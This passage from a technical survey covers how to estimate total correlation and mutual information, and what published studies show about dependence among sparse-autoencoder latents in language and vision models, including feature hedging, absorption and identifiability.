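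With many features, even the nearest neighbour is far away, and the assumption of constant density fails. Very strong dependence causes trouble even with two variables. Each count is at least k, so the formula cannot return more than ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is 8.3 nats for 10,000 samples and k = 3. An estimate near this ceiling is a sign of failure. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, add a self-consistency check for bias, error bars and a rule for choosing k. Foster and Grassberger suggest another check, which is to reject any estimate below the lower bound that the rank correlation implies. (The section on subspaces returns to neighbour distances as a training objective.)

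### Splitting total correlation into mutual-information terms

Neural networks can estimate mutual information between vectors with many coordinates, and the chain rule turns total correlation into a sum of such terms. *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds* (Cheng, Hao and Carin, 2020) uses two versions of the rule. The line-like version adds one feature at a time and estimates its mutual information with all the earlier ones. The tree-like version splits the features into halves, estimates the mutual information between the halves, and repeats the split inside each half. For n features, both versions need n − 1 terms.

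For each term they use a variational bound, an expression that a network makes as tight as it can. One of these is MINE (mutual information neural estimation). It trains a critic, a network f that turns a pair (x, y) into a number, to maximise

average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over re-paired samples).

Re-pairing means matching each x with a randomly chosen y, which removes the dependence. With exact averages, the expression is at most the mutual information for any critic, and equals it when f = ln[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))]. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, is a similar lower bound. InfoNCE is a lower bound that scores the real partner of x against the other samples in a batch, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. CLUB is an upper bound that compares how well x predicts its real partner with how well it predicts random ones. It is guaranteed to be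 an upper bound only when computed with the true conditional distribution, which a network can only approximate.

Cheng and colleagues tested these combinations on four Gaussian variables with total correlations from 2 to 10 nats. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE gave estimates below the true value, and CLUB gave estimates above it. The lower bounds did better with the tree, where the two sides of each term are similar in size. CLUB did better with the line, where its network predicts only one variable at a time.

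Chen (2023), in *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds*, repeated the four-variable test with 100 random covariance matrices at each true value from 1 to 10. The error and variance grew with the true value. Above 5, the error also correlated, at about 0.5 to 0.6, with the share of the estimate that came from the term between the two halves. The chain-rule split, which Chen blames for the error, is an exact identity, so the error must come from the bounds on the individual terms. Chen also trained a second network to predict the true value from the estimator's training curve. This greatly reduced the error, but the test used the same kind of four-variable Gaussian data as the training.

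The errors are likely to be much larger for a whole dictionary. The line-like version needs 16,383 networks for 16,384 latents, and errors in lower bounds add up because they all have the same sign. If each term were too low by only 0.01 nats, the total would be too low by about 164 nats.

### A single network for the whole total correlation

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization*, extend MINE to many variables by replacing the chain with a single critic that takes all the features at once. The first average is over real tokens, and the second is over samples in which each feature comes from a different, randomly chosen token. They developed the estimator as a training objective for combining sound, images and text, not for measurement. The section on variational autoencoders covers the related discriminator and minibatch estimators.

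The second average in the formula is hard to estimate when the dependence is strong. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows why. Suppose that the critic returns a large number F on every real sample and 0 on every shuffled sample. The computed bound is then F, however large F becomes in training. But with N shuffled samples, there is at least a 1 in 4 chance that none of them falls in a given region of probability 1/N. If the critic also returns F in that region, the true second average is at least e^F/N, and the true bound is at most ln N.

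McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, with batches of 128 samples. They added a difference-of-entropies estimator, which fits one probability model to x and another to x given y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 nats | True value 18.41 nats | True value 106.29 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
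| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE reaches only 4.85 nats (ln 128). MINE and NWJ give higher estimates but were unstable, and the table shows their results with settings that McAllester and Stratos chose using the true value. The difference of entropies had an advantage here because its models were Gaussian, like the data, but it did almost as well with logistic models (104.16 nats). Its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both entropy estimates can be too high.

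### Score-based and bridge estimators

Newer estimators use the methods behind image generators, which learn to remove noise. Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024), in *SΩI*, add Gaussian noise of variance 2t to every feature and compare two predictions of the clean values. One uses all the noisy features together. The other predicts each feature from its own noisy value alone. They prove that

TC = ∫ (1/4t²) · E‖prediction from all − separate predictions‖² dt,

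where the integral runs over all noise levels t. If the features are independent, the others don't help to predict any of them, so the two predictions agree and the integral is zero. One network learns all the predictions, which avoids the accumulation of errors along a chain.

Tests of the method used ten variables of up to 20 dimensions each, with 100,000 training samples. They evaluated its estimates of O-information, which is total correlation minus dual total correlation. These estimates stayed accurate as the dimension grew, while estimates built from chains of MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE or CLUB terms became less accurate.

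Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBridge*, estimate mutual information from random paths that lead from x to y. One network learns the average direction of travel at each point, for real pairs and for re-paired ones. The mutual information is proportional to the average squared difference between the two directions. On synthetic images with known mutual information, the mean absolute errors were:

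| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| InfoBridge | 0.38 |
| MIENF (normalizing flows) | 0.45 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion model) | 0.56 |
| MINE | 0.92 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.15 |
| NWJ | 1.24 |
| InfoNCE | 1.44 |

In a test on 1,024-dimensional embeddings from a protein language model, with about 20,600 training pairs, InfoBridge had an error of 0.04, compared with 9.29 for MINDE-C. It also gave the most accurate estimates in tests where the true values ranged from 10 to 80. Kholkin and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, but this assumes that the network learns the directions perfectly. They also derive a version for general Kullback–Leibler divergences, which would cover total correlation, but their benchmarks only test two variables at a time.

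Other recent tools also estimate mutual information between two variables. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 625,000 synthetic distributions to predict mutual information directly from a sample, with well-calibrated error intervals. *NMINE* (2026) estimates normalised mutual information, and was more accurate than a nearest-neighbour baseline on Gaussian data of one to eight dimensions. These benchmarks are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on thousands of mostly-zero latents, so a check on data of that kind is still necessary. The section on ICA covers matrix-based entropy, which avoids estimating densities.

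### What no estimator can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on high-confidence lower bounds for mutual information. Suppose a method computes a lower bound from N independent samples, and the bound is correct with probability at least 0.99 for every possible distribution. Then for N ≥ 50, whatever the distribution, the method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. This is about 33 nats for a million samples. A related theorem covers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a known distribution p and a distribution q available only through samples. Its limit is ln N, or about 14 nats for a million samples.

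A moderate sample cannot distinguish a high-entropy source from one that picks patterns from a long stored list. For example, a source could pick at random from a list of 10¹⁴ patterns, all drawn beforehand from the 16,384 independent latents. Its joint entropy is at most 46.5 bits, so its total correlation is about 557 bits. A million draws from the list have only about a 0.5% chance of picking any stored pattern twice, so the sample looks just like one from the independent latents, whose total correlation is zero.

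So nobody can prove from a million tokens that a large dictionary has low total correlation without assuming something about the kinds of dependence that could be present.

The theorem allows estimates above the limit if they come without a guarantee, which is why InfoBridge and the difference of entropies can succeed. It also allows guarantees that rest on assumptions, such as a Gaussian distribution. Finally, it allows high lower bounds on the total correlation of many on/off features, because the entropy of each feature is at most 1 bit and easy to estimate. For example, if a thousand coins all agree on each of 100 tosses, we can be about 99% confident that their total correlation is more than 800 bits, although 2 ln N + 5 is about 14 nats.

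The same idea works for latents. We can train a model to give a probability to each whole pattern of latents, for example by predicting each latent from the ones before it. Its average loss on unseen tokens is an upper estimate of the joint entropy, so subtracting this loss from the sum of the separate entropies gives a lower estimate of total correlation. McAllester and Stratos's error formula for such losses depends on the largest possible loss on a single sample. If that maximum is 2,000 bits, the average over a million independent tokens is accurate to about 3.3 bits with 99% confidence.

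A high value from this method is good evidence of dependence, but a low value may only mean that the model is weak. For example, a model that ignores all dependence would give a value of zero.

### What pairwise scores miss

Because total correlation is so hard to estimate, researchers often report correlations or mutual information between pairs of features instead. These pairwise measures help find particular related features, but their sum can be far above total correlation, as with the thousand Gaussian features, or far below it, as with the exclusive-or bits.

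Small errors also add up. With a million tokens, the mutual information estimated from counts for two independent on/off latents averages about 0.0000005 nats, when the true value is zero. Summed over the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this error is about 67 nats, or 97 bits.

If the chosen pairs link the features without forming loops, the sum of their mutual information is a lower bound on the total correlation, by the chain rule. The bound can be very loose. For the thousand Gaussian features, it is 0.05 nats, while the total correlation is 3.8 nats. The strongest pairs should be selected on one set of documents and measured on another, because the largest of millions of noisy scores will be too high.

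Linear correlations miss some dependence even between two variables. Foster and Grassberger compared one cancer gene with 12,599 others across 336 conditions. Some genes had a rank correlation below 0.1 with the cancer gene but an estimated mutual information above 0.3 nats, apparently because the sample mixed two populations of cells.

### A procedure for measuring it

Neighbouring tokens share a topic and often a sentence, so they are not independent samples. A million tokens from 1,000 documents contain only 1,000 independent observations of anything that is fixed within a document. It is better to take a few widely spaced tokens from each of many documents, and to compute error bars by resampling documents instead of tokens. Any model the estimator trains needs separate documents for training and testing.

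**Shuffling each feature separately gives a baseline for the estimate.** Permuting a feature's values across tokens keeps its distribution but breaks its link to the other features. When every feature gets a different permutation, the true total correlation of the shuffled data is zero. In a similar check on real text, McAllester and Stratos's estimator gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits after they shuffled the pairs.

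For Gaussian data, subtracting the baseline removes the bias. For pattern counts on a whole dictionary, the subtraction gives a meaningless result. The count-based estimate for the independent latents is 584 bits both before and after shuffling, and the difference would also be close to zero for many dependent dictionaries. If the baseline is close to the estimate from the unshuffled data, the estimator has probably failed, and the features may or may not be independent. Shuffling only within each kind of text gives a second baseline, which keeps the dependence that comes from mixing kinds of text.

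**The method should also be tested on a known dependence**, because a method that always gives zero would pass the shuffle test. For example, a study can overwrite 100 of the shuffled latents with copies of 100 others. If each copied latent fires on 1 token in 256, this adds 3.7 bits of total correlation, and the estimate should rise by about that amount. Adding three fair coins, with the third set to the exclusive-or of the first two, should raise it by 1 bit. This tests whether the method can detect dependence that no pair of variables shows. The planted amount should be similar to the difference the study hopes to detect.

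**Varying the sample size** can correct an estimate. One repeats the estimate on half and a quarter of the documents, plots the results against 1/N, and extends the line to 1/N = 0. For the thousand Gaussian features, samples of 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 would give about 10, 16 and 29 nats. These points lie close to a straight line that reaches 3.8 nats at 1/N = 0. If the points form a curve, the method gives no reliable estimate. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) uses this method to correct its estimates for neurons and stimuli. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) applies it to neural estimators, and reports reliable results up to about 10 bits when the dependence comes from a few underlying dimensions.

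**Total correlation can be reported for small groups if the whole dictionary is out of reach.** Groups of about ten on/off latents are small enough to estimate it by counting. Random groups show the typical level of dependence, and groups of related latents, chosen using separate documents, show where it is strong. The total correlation of any group, or the sum over groups that do not overlap, is a lower bound on the value for the whole dictionary. The average for random groups can't simply be multiplied up to the whole dictionary, because total correlation per latent usually rises with group size. A report should therefore give the group size and how the groups were chosen, along with the shuffled baseline and the result of the planted test.

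## How dependent the features found by sparse autoencoders are

A literature search in December 2026 found no published value of total correlation for a full sparse-autoencoder dictionary. Researchers have counted how often pairs of latents fire together, fitted models of pairwise dependence, and studied how dependence in the data changes what an autoencoder learns. These results show that latents are dependent, but put only loose limits on their total correlation.

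### Which latents fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, compared how often latents fire on the same token with how often they would if they were independent. They used autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 latents for layer 8 of the language model GPT2-Small, and others for layer 12 of the larger Gemma-2-2b. The observed rates were more spread out than independence predicts, with many latents firing together much less often than predicted and some more often.

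The rare cases are weak evidence in wide dictionaries. The wider GPT2-Small autoencoders have about 30 active latents per token, so with 49,152 latents, a latent fires on about 1 in 1,600 tokens on average. In a sample of roughly two million tokens, two independent latents with that rate would fire together less than once on average.

Co-occurrence fell steadily as the dictionaries became wider, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that finer-grained latents fire more independently. But some of the fall would happen even if all latents were independent, since halving the firing rates of two independent latents cuts the expected rate at which they fire together to a quarter. Latents that fire together more often than independence predicts also became less common, which is better evidence for their view.

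To find groups, they scored each pair of latents by its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed weak links until no group had more than 200 latents. They describe most latents as independent, but the cut-off for a link depends on group size and does not test independence. For example, if two latents each fire on 1 token in 256, and fire together ten times as often as chance predicts, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.02, so the procedure could easily remove the link. Their mutual information is about 0.0003 bits, or just under 1% of the entropy of either latent.

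Some of the remaining groups had a clear joint meaning. In Gemma-2-2b, one latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of". Both fire on "most of", and their relative strengths vary with the quantity expressed, from "many of" to "almost all of". In layer 0 of GPT2-Small, one latent looks like a second detector for "Tuesday" when studied alone, but when studied with the latents for individual days, it turns out to mark day names without a space in front. Clarke and colleagues could still interpret most latents in such groups individually, so dependent latents can be easy to interpret.

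Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used a coarser measure, counting two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Their dictionary had about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 41 active per token on average, and they ran it on 50,000 documents. They grouped latents by several measures, including the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

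The groups also matched the directions of the latents better than chance, by 74 and 954 standard deviations in two tests. These figures show that the match is real, but they don't measure how strong it is. Latents with similar directions tended to have higher phi coefficients, and this tendency was stronger in layer 12 than in layer 0.

Latents that often fire in the same block may never fire on the same token. For example, latents for commas and full stops both fire in almost every block of English prose, but never on the same token. The groups that Li and colleagues found probably reflect the mix of documents, as in the half-code corpus.

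### Concepts that form a continuum

The values of a continuous concept, such as temperature, often lie along a curve or surface in a network's activations. Researchers call this shape a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines how latents represent manifolds in layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where days of the week form a circle and years form a helix.

Two latents can be correlated only because both depend on a third. To separate direct from indirect dependence, the researchers fitted a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off. The model gives each pattern of states the probability

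p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ),

where the first sum runs over latents and the second over pairs. The field hᵢ adjusts how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j depend on each other while all the other latents keep their states. Under this condition, switching j on multiplies the odds that i is on by e^(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 raises the odds about sevenfold, −0.5 lowers them by the same factor, and zero means that the two latents are independent given the others.

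For example, two latents that fire only on code are correlated in a mixed corpus, but the coupling between them can be close to zero if other latents indicate that the text is code. Computing the exact probabilities would require a sum over all 2ⁿ patterns, so the researchers instead fitted the couplings to predict each latent from all the others.

They describe three ways latents can represent a manifold. They refer to the last two as forms of tiling, because each latent or group covers only part of the shape.

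| Pattern | How the latents represent the manifold | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | One small group fires on every value, and the strengths give the position | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Each latent fires on its own stretch | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Overlapping sets of redundant latents cover each stretch | Mixed |

The first test used autoencoders with 512 latents on artificial data. Each input combined 4 of 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when they allowed about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds split across unrelated latents, and with many more, dilution occurred.

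The Llama autoencoders mostly showed dilution. Reconstructions of each manifold improved as more latents were used, levelling off only when the number of latents was well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold for years, some latents followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others followed the decade.

They also compared ways of grouping nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability of firing together separated the three concepts most clearly, while similarity of direction and correlation of strengths failed to separate them. The Ising method also worked on a dictionary of 32,768 latents, where it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, along with a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The paper warns that such groups are unreliable when latents respond to several concepts.

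Capture and shattering have very different effects on total correlation. Three latents that always fire together, on 1 token in 256, have an on/off total correlation of 0.074 bits. If seven latents, one for each day of the week, each fire on 1 token in 256 but never together, their total correlation is only 0.0005 bits. It would rise to 1.33 bits if every token in the sample named a day and all days were equally common. A dictionary can therefore shatter many concepts and still have a low total correlation on general text.

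### How dependent features distort the dictionary

An autoencoder's latents may not match the network's own features, and dependence between the features is one reason. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies an autoencoder with too few latents. In the simplest case, the autoencoder has one latent, and the data contain two features with directions w₁ and w₂ at right angles. Each feature has strength 1 when it is on.

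Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is on. It adds w₁ + c·w₂ to the reconstruction, and the decoder's bias adds β·w₂ to every input. The amount of w₂ in the reconstruction is then β when feature 1 is off and β + c when it is on. The squared error is smallest when each amount equals the probability that feature 2 is on in that case, so

c = P(2 on | 1 on) − P(2 on | 1 off).

If the features are independent, c is zero and the latent represents feature 1 alone. If instead feature 1 is on for 25% of inputs, and feature 2 is on for 20% of those and never otherwise, then c is 0.2 and the latent's direction is w₁ + 0.2w₂. This mixing reduces the squared error from 0.0475 to 0.04, so training favors it even though the latent no longer represents a single feature.

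Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. When they trained an autoencoder on these probabilities, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, slightly more than in the calculation, and the encoder had also picked up feature 2. They found no mixing when the features were independent. When feature 2 was less likely to be on if feature 1 was, the latent contained a negative amount of feature 2. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also finds that the mixing has the same sign as the correlation in a model with more features. An autoencoder with two latents recovered both features when they were merely correlated.

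Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to trained autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how much the old latents' directions changed along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. The change was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

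Hedging also makes reconstruction a poor guide to whether latents are correct. When *SynthSAEBench* raised the correlations between its artificial features, most autoencoder designs reconstructed the data better, but scores for detecting the true features fell. Correlation had a smaller effect than superposition.

Wide dictionaries have a different problem, which arises when one feature is on only if a more general one is. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have directions at right angles, and a mention of a labrador turns both on with strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activity of 2, but a single latent along the sum of the two directions would have an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. An L1 penalty on total activity therefore favours a "labrador" latent that includes the dog direction, while the "dog" latent stays off. Researchers call this feature absorption. If the general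 latent disappears and only specific ones remain, they call it feature splitting.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that a dictionary that is optimal under this penalty cannot keep such a hierarchy. Suppose two latents are each sometimes zero, and let θ be the angle between their directions. Take the values of latent 2 on all inputs where latent 1 is off, and divide each by latent 2's overall mean. In an optimal dictionary, the range of the results must include 1 − cos θ, and the same must hold with the latents swapped. If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, its value is always zero when "dog" is off, so 1 − cos θ must be zero, which means that the two latents have the same direction.

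Absorption can greatly reduce total correlation. Suppose that 1% of tokens refer to dogs and 0.1% to labradors. If the "dog" latent fires on all dogs, it and the "labrador" latent have a mutual information of 0.0067 bits. If it doesn't fire on labradors, this falls to 0.000013 bits, about 500 times less. But the "dog" latent is also harder to describe, because it now means "dogs other than labradors". A lower total correlation therefore doesn't always mean that the latents are more interpretable.

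Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT2-Small. On text like its training data, none of 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents broke it. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words fired on French text whenever a latent for "as" or "like" did. Pairs that pass the test can still be strongly dependent. Two latents at right angles pass if each fires above its mean on just one token where the other is off, even if they otherwise always fire together.

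### Dependence between positions

So far, "dependence" has meant dependence between latents at the same position. The latents at one position can also depend on those at the next. If z₁ and z₂ are the vectors of latents at two positions, the rule for blocks of coordinates gives a total correlation of

TC(z₁) + TC(z₂) + I(z₁; z₂).

The first two terms can be zero while the third is large. For example, independent latents for the topic and tone of a text might each stay on or off for whole paragraphs. Their total correlation at a single position would be zero, but each latent would be easy to predict from its own value at the previous position.

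*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual training objective ignores this dependence. A vision model divides an image into small patches, and an autoencoder encodes each patch separately. Minimising the usual loss, summed over patches, is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under Gaussian noise and a prior that treats patches as independent. The sparse-coding penalty similarly corresponds to a prior that treats amplitudes as independent. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing about their positions leads training to favour a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces.

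Mencattini and colleagues credit the probabilistic part of this argument to Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), who developed it for language models. *Priors in Time*, the 2025 paper, argues that treating tokens as independent harms the dictionary because it ignores the temporal structure of text. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than random patches from the same image did, so a prior that treats patches as independent does not fit the data.

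Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. The encoder estimates the smooth part using only neighbouring patches, then uses the local part to account for what remains. Extra penalties encourage neighbours to have similar smooth parts and different local parts.

Spatial-SAE was compared with four standard designs on artificial images with known features, in 300 settings each. The designs differ in how they keep latents sparse. Top-K fixes the number active on each patch, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The table gives the share of settings in which Spatial-SAE did better.

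| Standard design | Recovery of the true features | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% |

Recovery improved on average in 288 of 300 settings (96%). Reconstruction got worse in every setting for three of the designs but improved in every setting for JumpReLU. Mencattini and colleagues built spatial structure into the artificial images, which favours Spatial-SAE, although they did not generate the images from its exact prior. Adding the spatial penalties to a model with the same split code raised its detection score (F1) by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the gains did not come only from splitting the code.

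On DINOv2 activations, Spatial-SAE with Top-K raised the score for matching labelled object classes from 57.5 to 65.4. Its features also scored higher for interpretability when a language model rated them without being shown their source. However, Spatial-SAE explained a smaller share of the variance than the standard autoencoder, and the gap grew from 0.11 for coarse patterns to 0.37 for the finest.

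Spatial-SAE's results support modelling the dependence between patches. They are not evidence that making latents independent improves interpretability, because Spatial-SAE encourages dependence between positions, whereas a total correlation penalty discourages dependence between latents.

### What pairwise evidence implies about total correlation

Any pair of dependent latents shows that a dictionary's total correlation is above zero, but the lower bound that pairs provide is small. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents that each fire on 1 token in 256, and a study finds 16,383 pairs that connect all the latents without forming loops. If the latents in each pair fire together ten times as often as they would by chance, the mutual information of the pairs adds up to 5.2 bits. The total correlation must be at least that large, but 5.2 bits is less than 1% of the 604-bit cap for this dictionary.

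An Ising model could give a better bound. Among all distributions with the same firing rates and the same rates of firing together, the matching Ising model has the largest joint entropy. Its total correlation is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and the highest that pairwise rates alone can give. Calculating this bound requires estimating the model's entropy, which involves a sum over 2^32,768 patterns for the Llama dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports couplings but no estimate of this entropy. Its fitting method also penalises large couplings, so the fitted model would match the measured rates only approximately.

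Even an exact Ising model would miss dependence that doesn't appear in any pair of latents, as in the exclusive-or triple. The paper cites evidence that pairwise models explain most of the dependence between biological neurons, but it is unknown whether this holds for latents. Pairwise data can therefore show that a dictionary's total correlation is high, but not that it is low.

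## What a low or high value says about meaning

Even a reliable value of total correlation does not show whether features are meaningful, because features can be independent without being meaningful, and accurate detectors of real concepts are often dependent. The best argument for reading a low value as a sign of meaningful features, and a high value as a sign of tangled ones, is that people can only understand a large network by studying its features separately.

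### Understanding features one at a time

*Interpretability as Compression* makes the argument in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to send a network's activations. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs, so nobody can study every combination. The paper therefore requires independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of a whole code is approximately the sum of the explanations of its features. This sum is vector addition for activations and closer to joining for explanations in words, as when "big", "blue" and "ball" make "big blue ball".

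The description of a code is then a list of separate descriptions whose lengths add up. The paper gives an example for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000. Each active latent needs 7 bits for its value and about 14.6 bits to identify the latent, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 neurons directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

If the sender knows how often each value occurs, describing latent i takes H(zᵢ) bits on average. Total correlation is then the average number of extra bits needed to describe the latents separately instead of jointly, as in the first section. Latents can be described separately even when they are dependent, but this takes as few bits as a joint description only when they are independent.

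Additivity does not require independence. The paper notes that any linear decoder is additive, because each latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction regardless of the others. It also allows trees of latents in which a child can be active only if its parent is. In the earlier example, "dog" is on for 1% of tokens, and "labrador" is on for 0.1% and only when "dog" is. Sending the "labrador" latent separately takes 0.0114 bits per token, but only 0.0047 bits if the receiver already knows whether "dog" is on. The difference of 0.0067 bits is their mutual information, so the two latents are strongly dependent, but each is easy to explain.

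Additivity in the decoder is also a weak requirement, since even a linear decoder with random directions meets it. It doesn't guarantee that verbal explanations of the latents add up. Clarke and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2b, the latents for "some of" and "all of" both fire on "most of", whose meaning is not the sum of the other two. Total correlation can't detect this, because it depends only on how often combinations of latents occur, not on what they mean.

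Minimising total correlation can favour features that are harder to explain. Suppose that concepts A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has a latent for each concept. Another has three latents that never fire together, for "both", "A only" and "B only". The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same joint entropy, so the one with the lower total correlation also has the shorter description. If A and B are independent, that is the first dictionary, with 0 bits against 0.016. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, it is the second, with 0.006 bits against 0.258, even though its latents have more awkward definitions. *Interpretability as Compression* uses this toy case to show when splitting a feature shortens the description.

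### Rotating Gaussian features

Suppose n independent Gaussian features have mean zero and equal variance. Their joint density depends only on x₁² + … + xₙ², the squared distance from the origin. No rotation changes this distance, so the features have the same joint density after any rotation. They are therefore still independent, and their total correlation is still zero.

For example, one feature might measure how positive a text is and another how formal it is. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one feature that is high for positive, formal text and another that is high for positive, informal text. If the original features are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the new ones are too. With 768 such features, a rotation has 294,528 free angles, and total correlation is zero for every choice of angles, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

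Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the problem by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, and n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances. A linear map that mixes n sources into n observed variables has n² entries, so the data cannot determine them all.

Unequal variances don't help identify the right basis, because rescaling the features makes the variances equal. Nearly Gaussian features have nearly the same total correlation in every rotated basis, so sampling error can determine which basis has the lowest measured value. Sparse latents are far from Gaussian, so this argument applies mainly to dense features such as directions in activation space.

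### Building an independent code from any two variables

If the features can be nonlinear functions of the activation, an independent code always exists for continuous variables, whatever their distribution. Georges Darmois gave the construction in the early 1950s. For two variables x₁ and x₂, keep x₁ and replace x₂ with

z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

which is the rank of x₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the values that occur with this x₁. For any given x₁, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distribution of z is therefore the same whatever x₁ is, which makes the two independent.

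For example, let x₁ be the share of an article that is about France and x₂ the share that is about Paris. Suppose x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₂ is uniform between 0 and x₁. Their mutual information is about 0.58 nats. The construction gives z = x₂/x₁, the share of the material about France that is about Paris. z is independent of x₁ and has a clear meaning.

But the construction works just as well in the other order. Keeping x₂ and replacing x₁ with its rank gives 1 − ln x₁/ln x₂, which is independent of x₂ but has no obvious meaning. Both codes have a total correlation of zero, and the original values can be recovered from either.

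There are many more such codes, because we can first replace the kept variable with almost any smooth function of x₁ and x₂. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since any observed variable would count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) summarises Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 proof for any number of variables, which adds one variable at a time and replaces each with its rank given all the earlier ones.

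Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that the construction gives independent outputs even if the sources that generated the data were dependent. An independent code is therefore not evidence that the sources are independent.

Knowing the exact distribution of each true source doesn't solve the problem either. Gresele and colleagues describe a map that converts each source to a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians, and converts them back to the original distributions. With two independent uniform features and a 45-degree rotation, the map gives two new features that are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both originals. Their total correlation is therefore zero, whereas rotating the uniform square directly raised it to 0.307 nats.

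A sparse autoencoder with a linear decoder can't use such flexible maps, but a variational autoencoder can. The section on variational autoencoders covers the related impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

### Assumptions that make features identifiable

Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, except for trivial changes such as order and scale. Independence alone is too weak to identify features, so researchers add other assumptions.

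One option is to assume that the sources mix linearly and that at most one of them is Gaussian. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) rederives the classical result that independent sources are then identifiable. Independence and linearity alone determine the sources only up to rotation, and the non-Gaussian distributions reduce this ambiguity to reordering and changes of sign (see the section on ICA).

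For nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that use additional structure in the data. If the sources are time series, mutual independence at every time lag imposes many more conditions than independence at a single moment. A known variable that changes the sources' distributions, such as the segment of a recording, has a similar effect. The sources are then identifiable up to a function of each one, provided that they vary enough. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the mixing. They assume that small changes in different sources move the observed data in perpendicular directions, which rules out many of the known counterexamples.

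Sparsity can replace independence. Squires and Ravikumar consider codes with at most s non-zero entries and a linear decoder. The spark of the decoder's dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2s, two different codes can't produce the same activation. If they did, the decoder would map their difference to zero, and since that difference has at most 2s non-zero entries, at most 2s directions would be linearly dependent. Under this condition, the dictionary is identifiable up to the order and scale of its directions.

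The result requires every combination of s concepts to have some chance of occurring, which excludes strict hierarchies such as "dog" and "labrador". The concepts do not have to be independent. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the spark condition, and checking it directly would mean examining an enormous number of combinations of directions.

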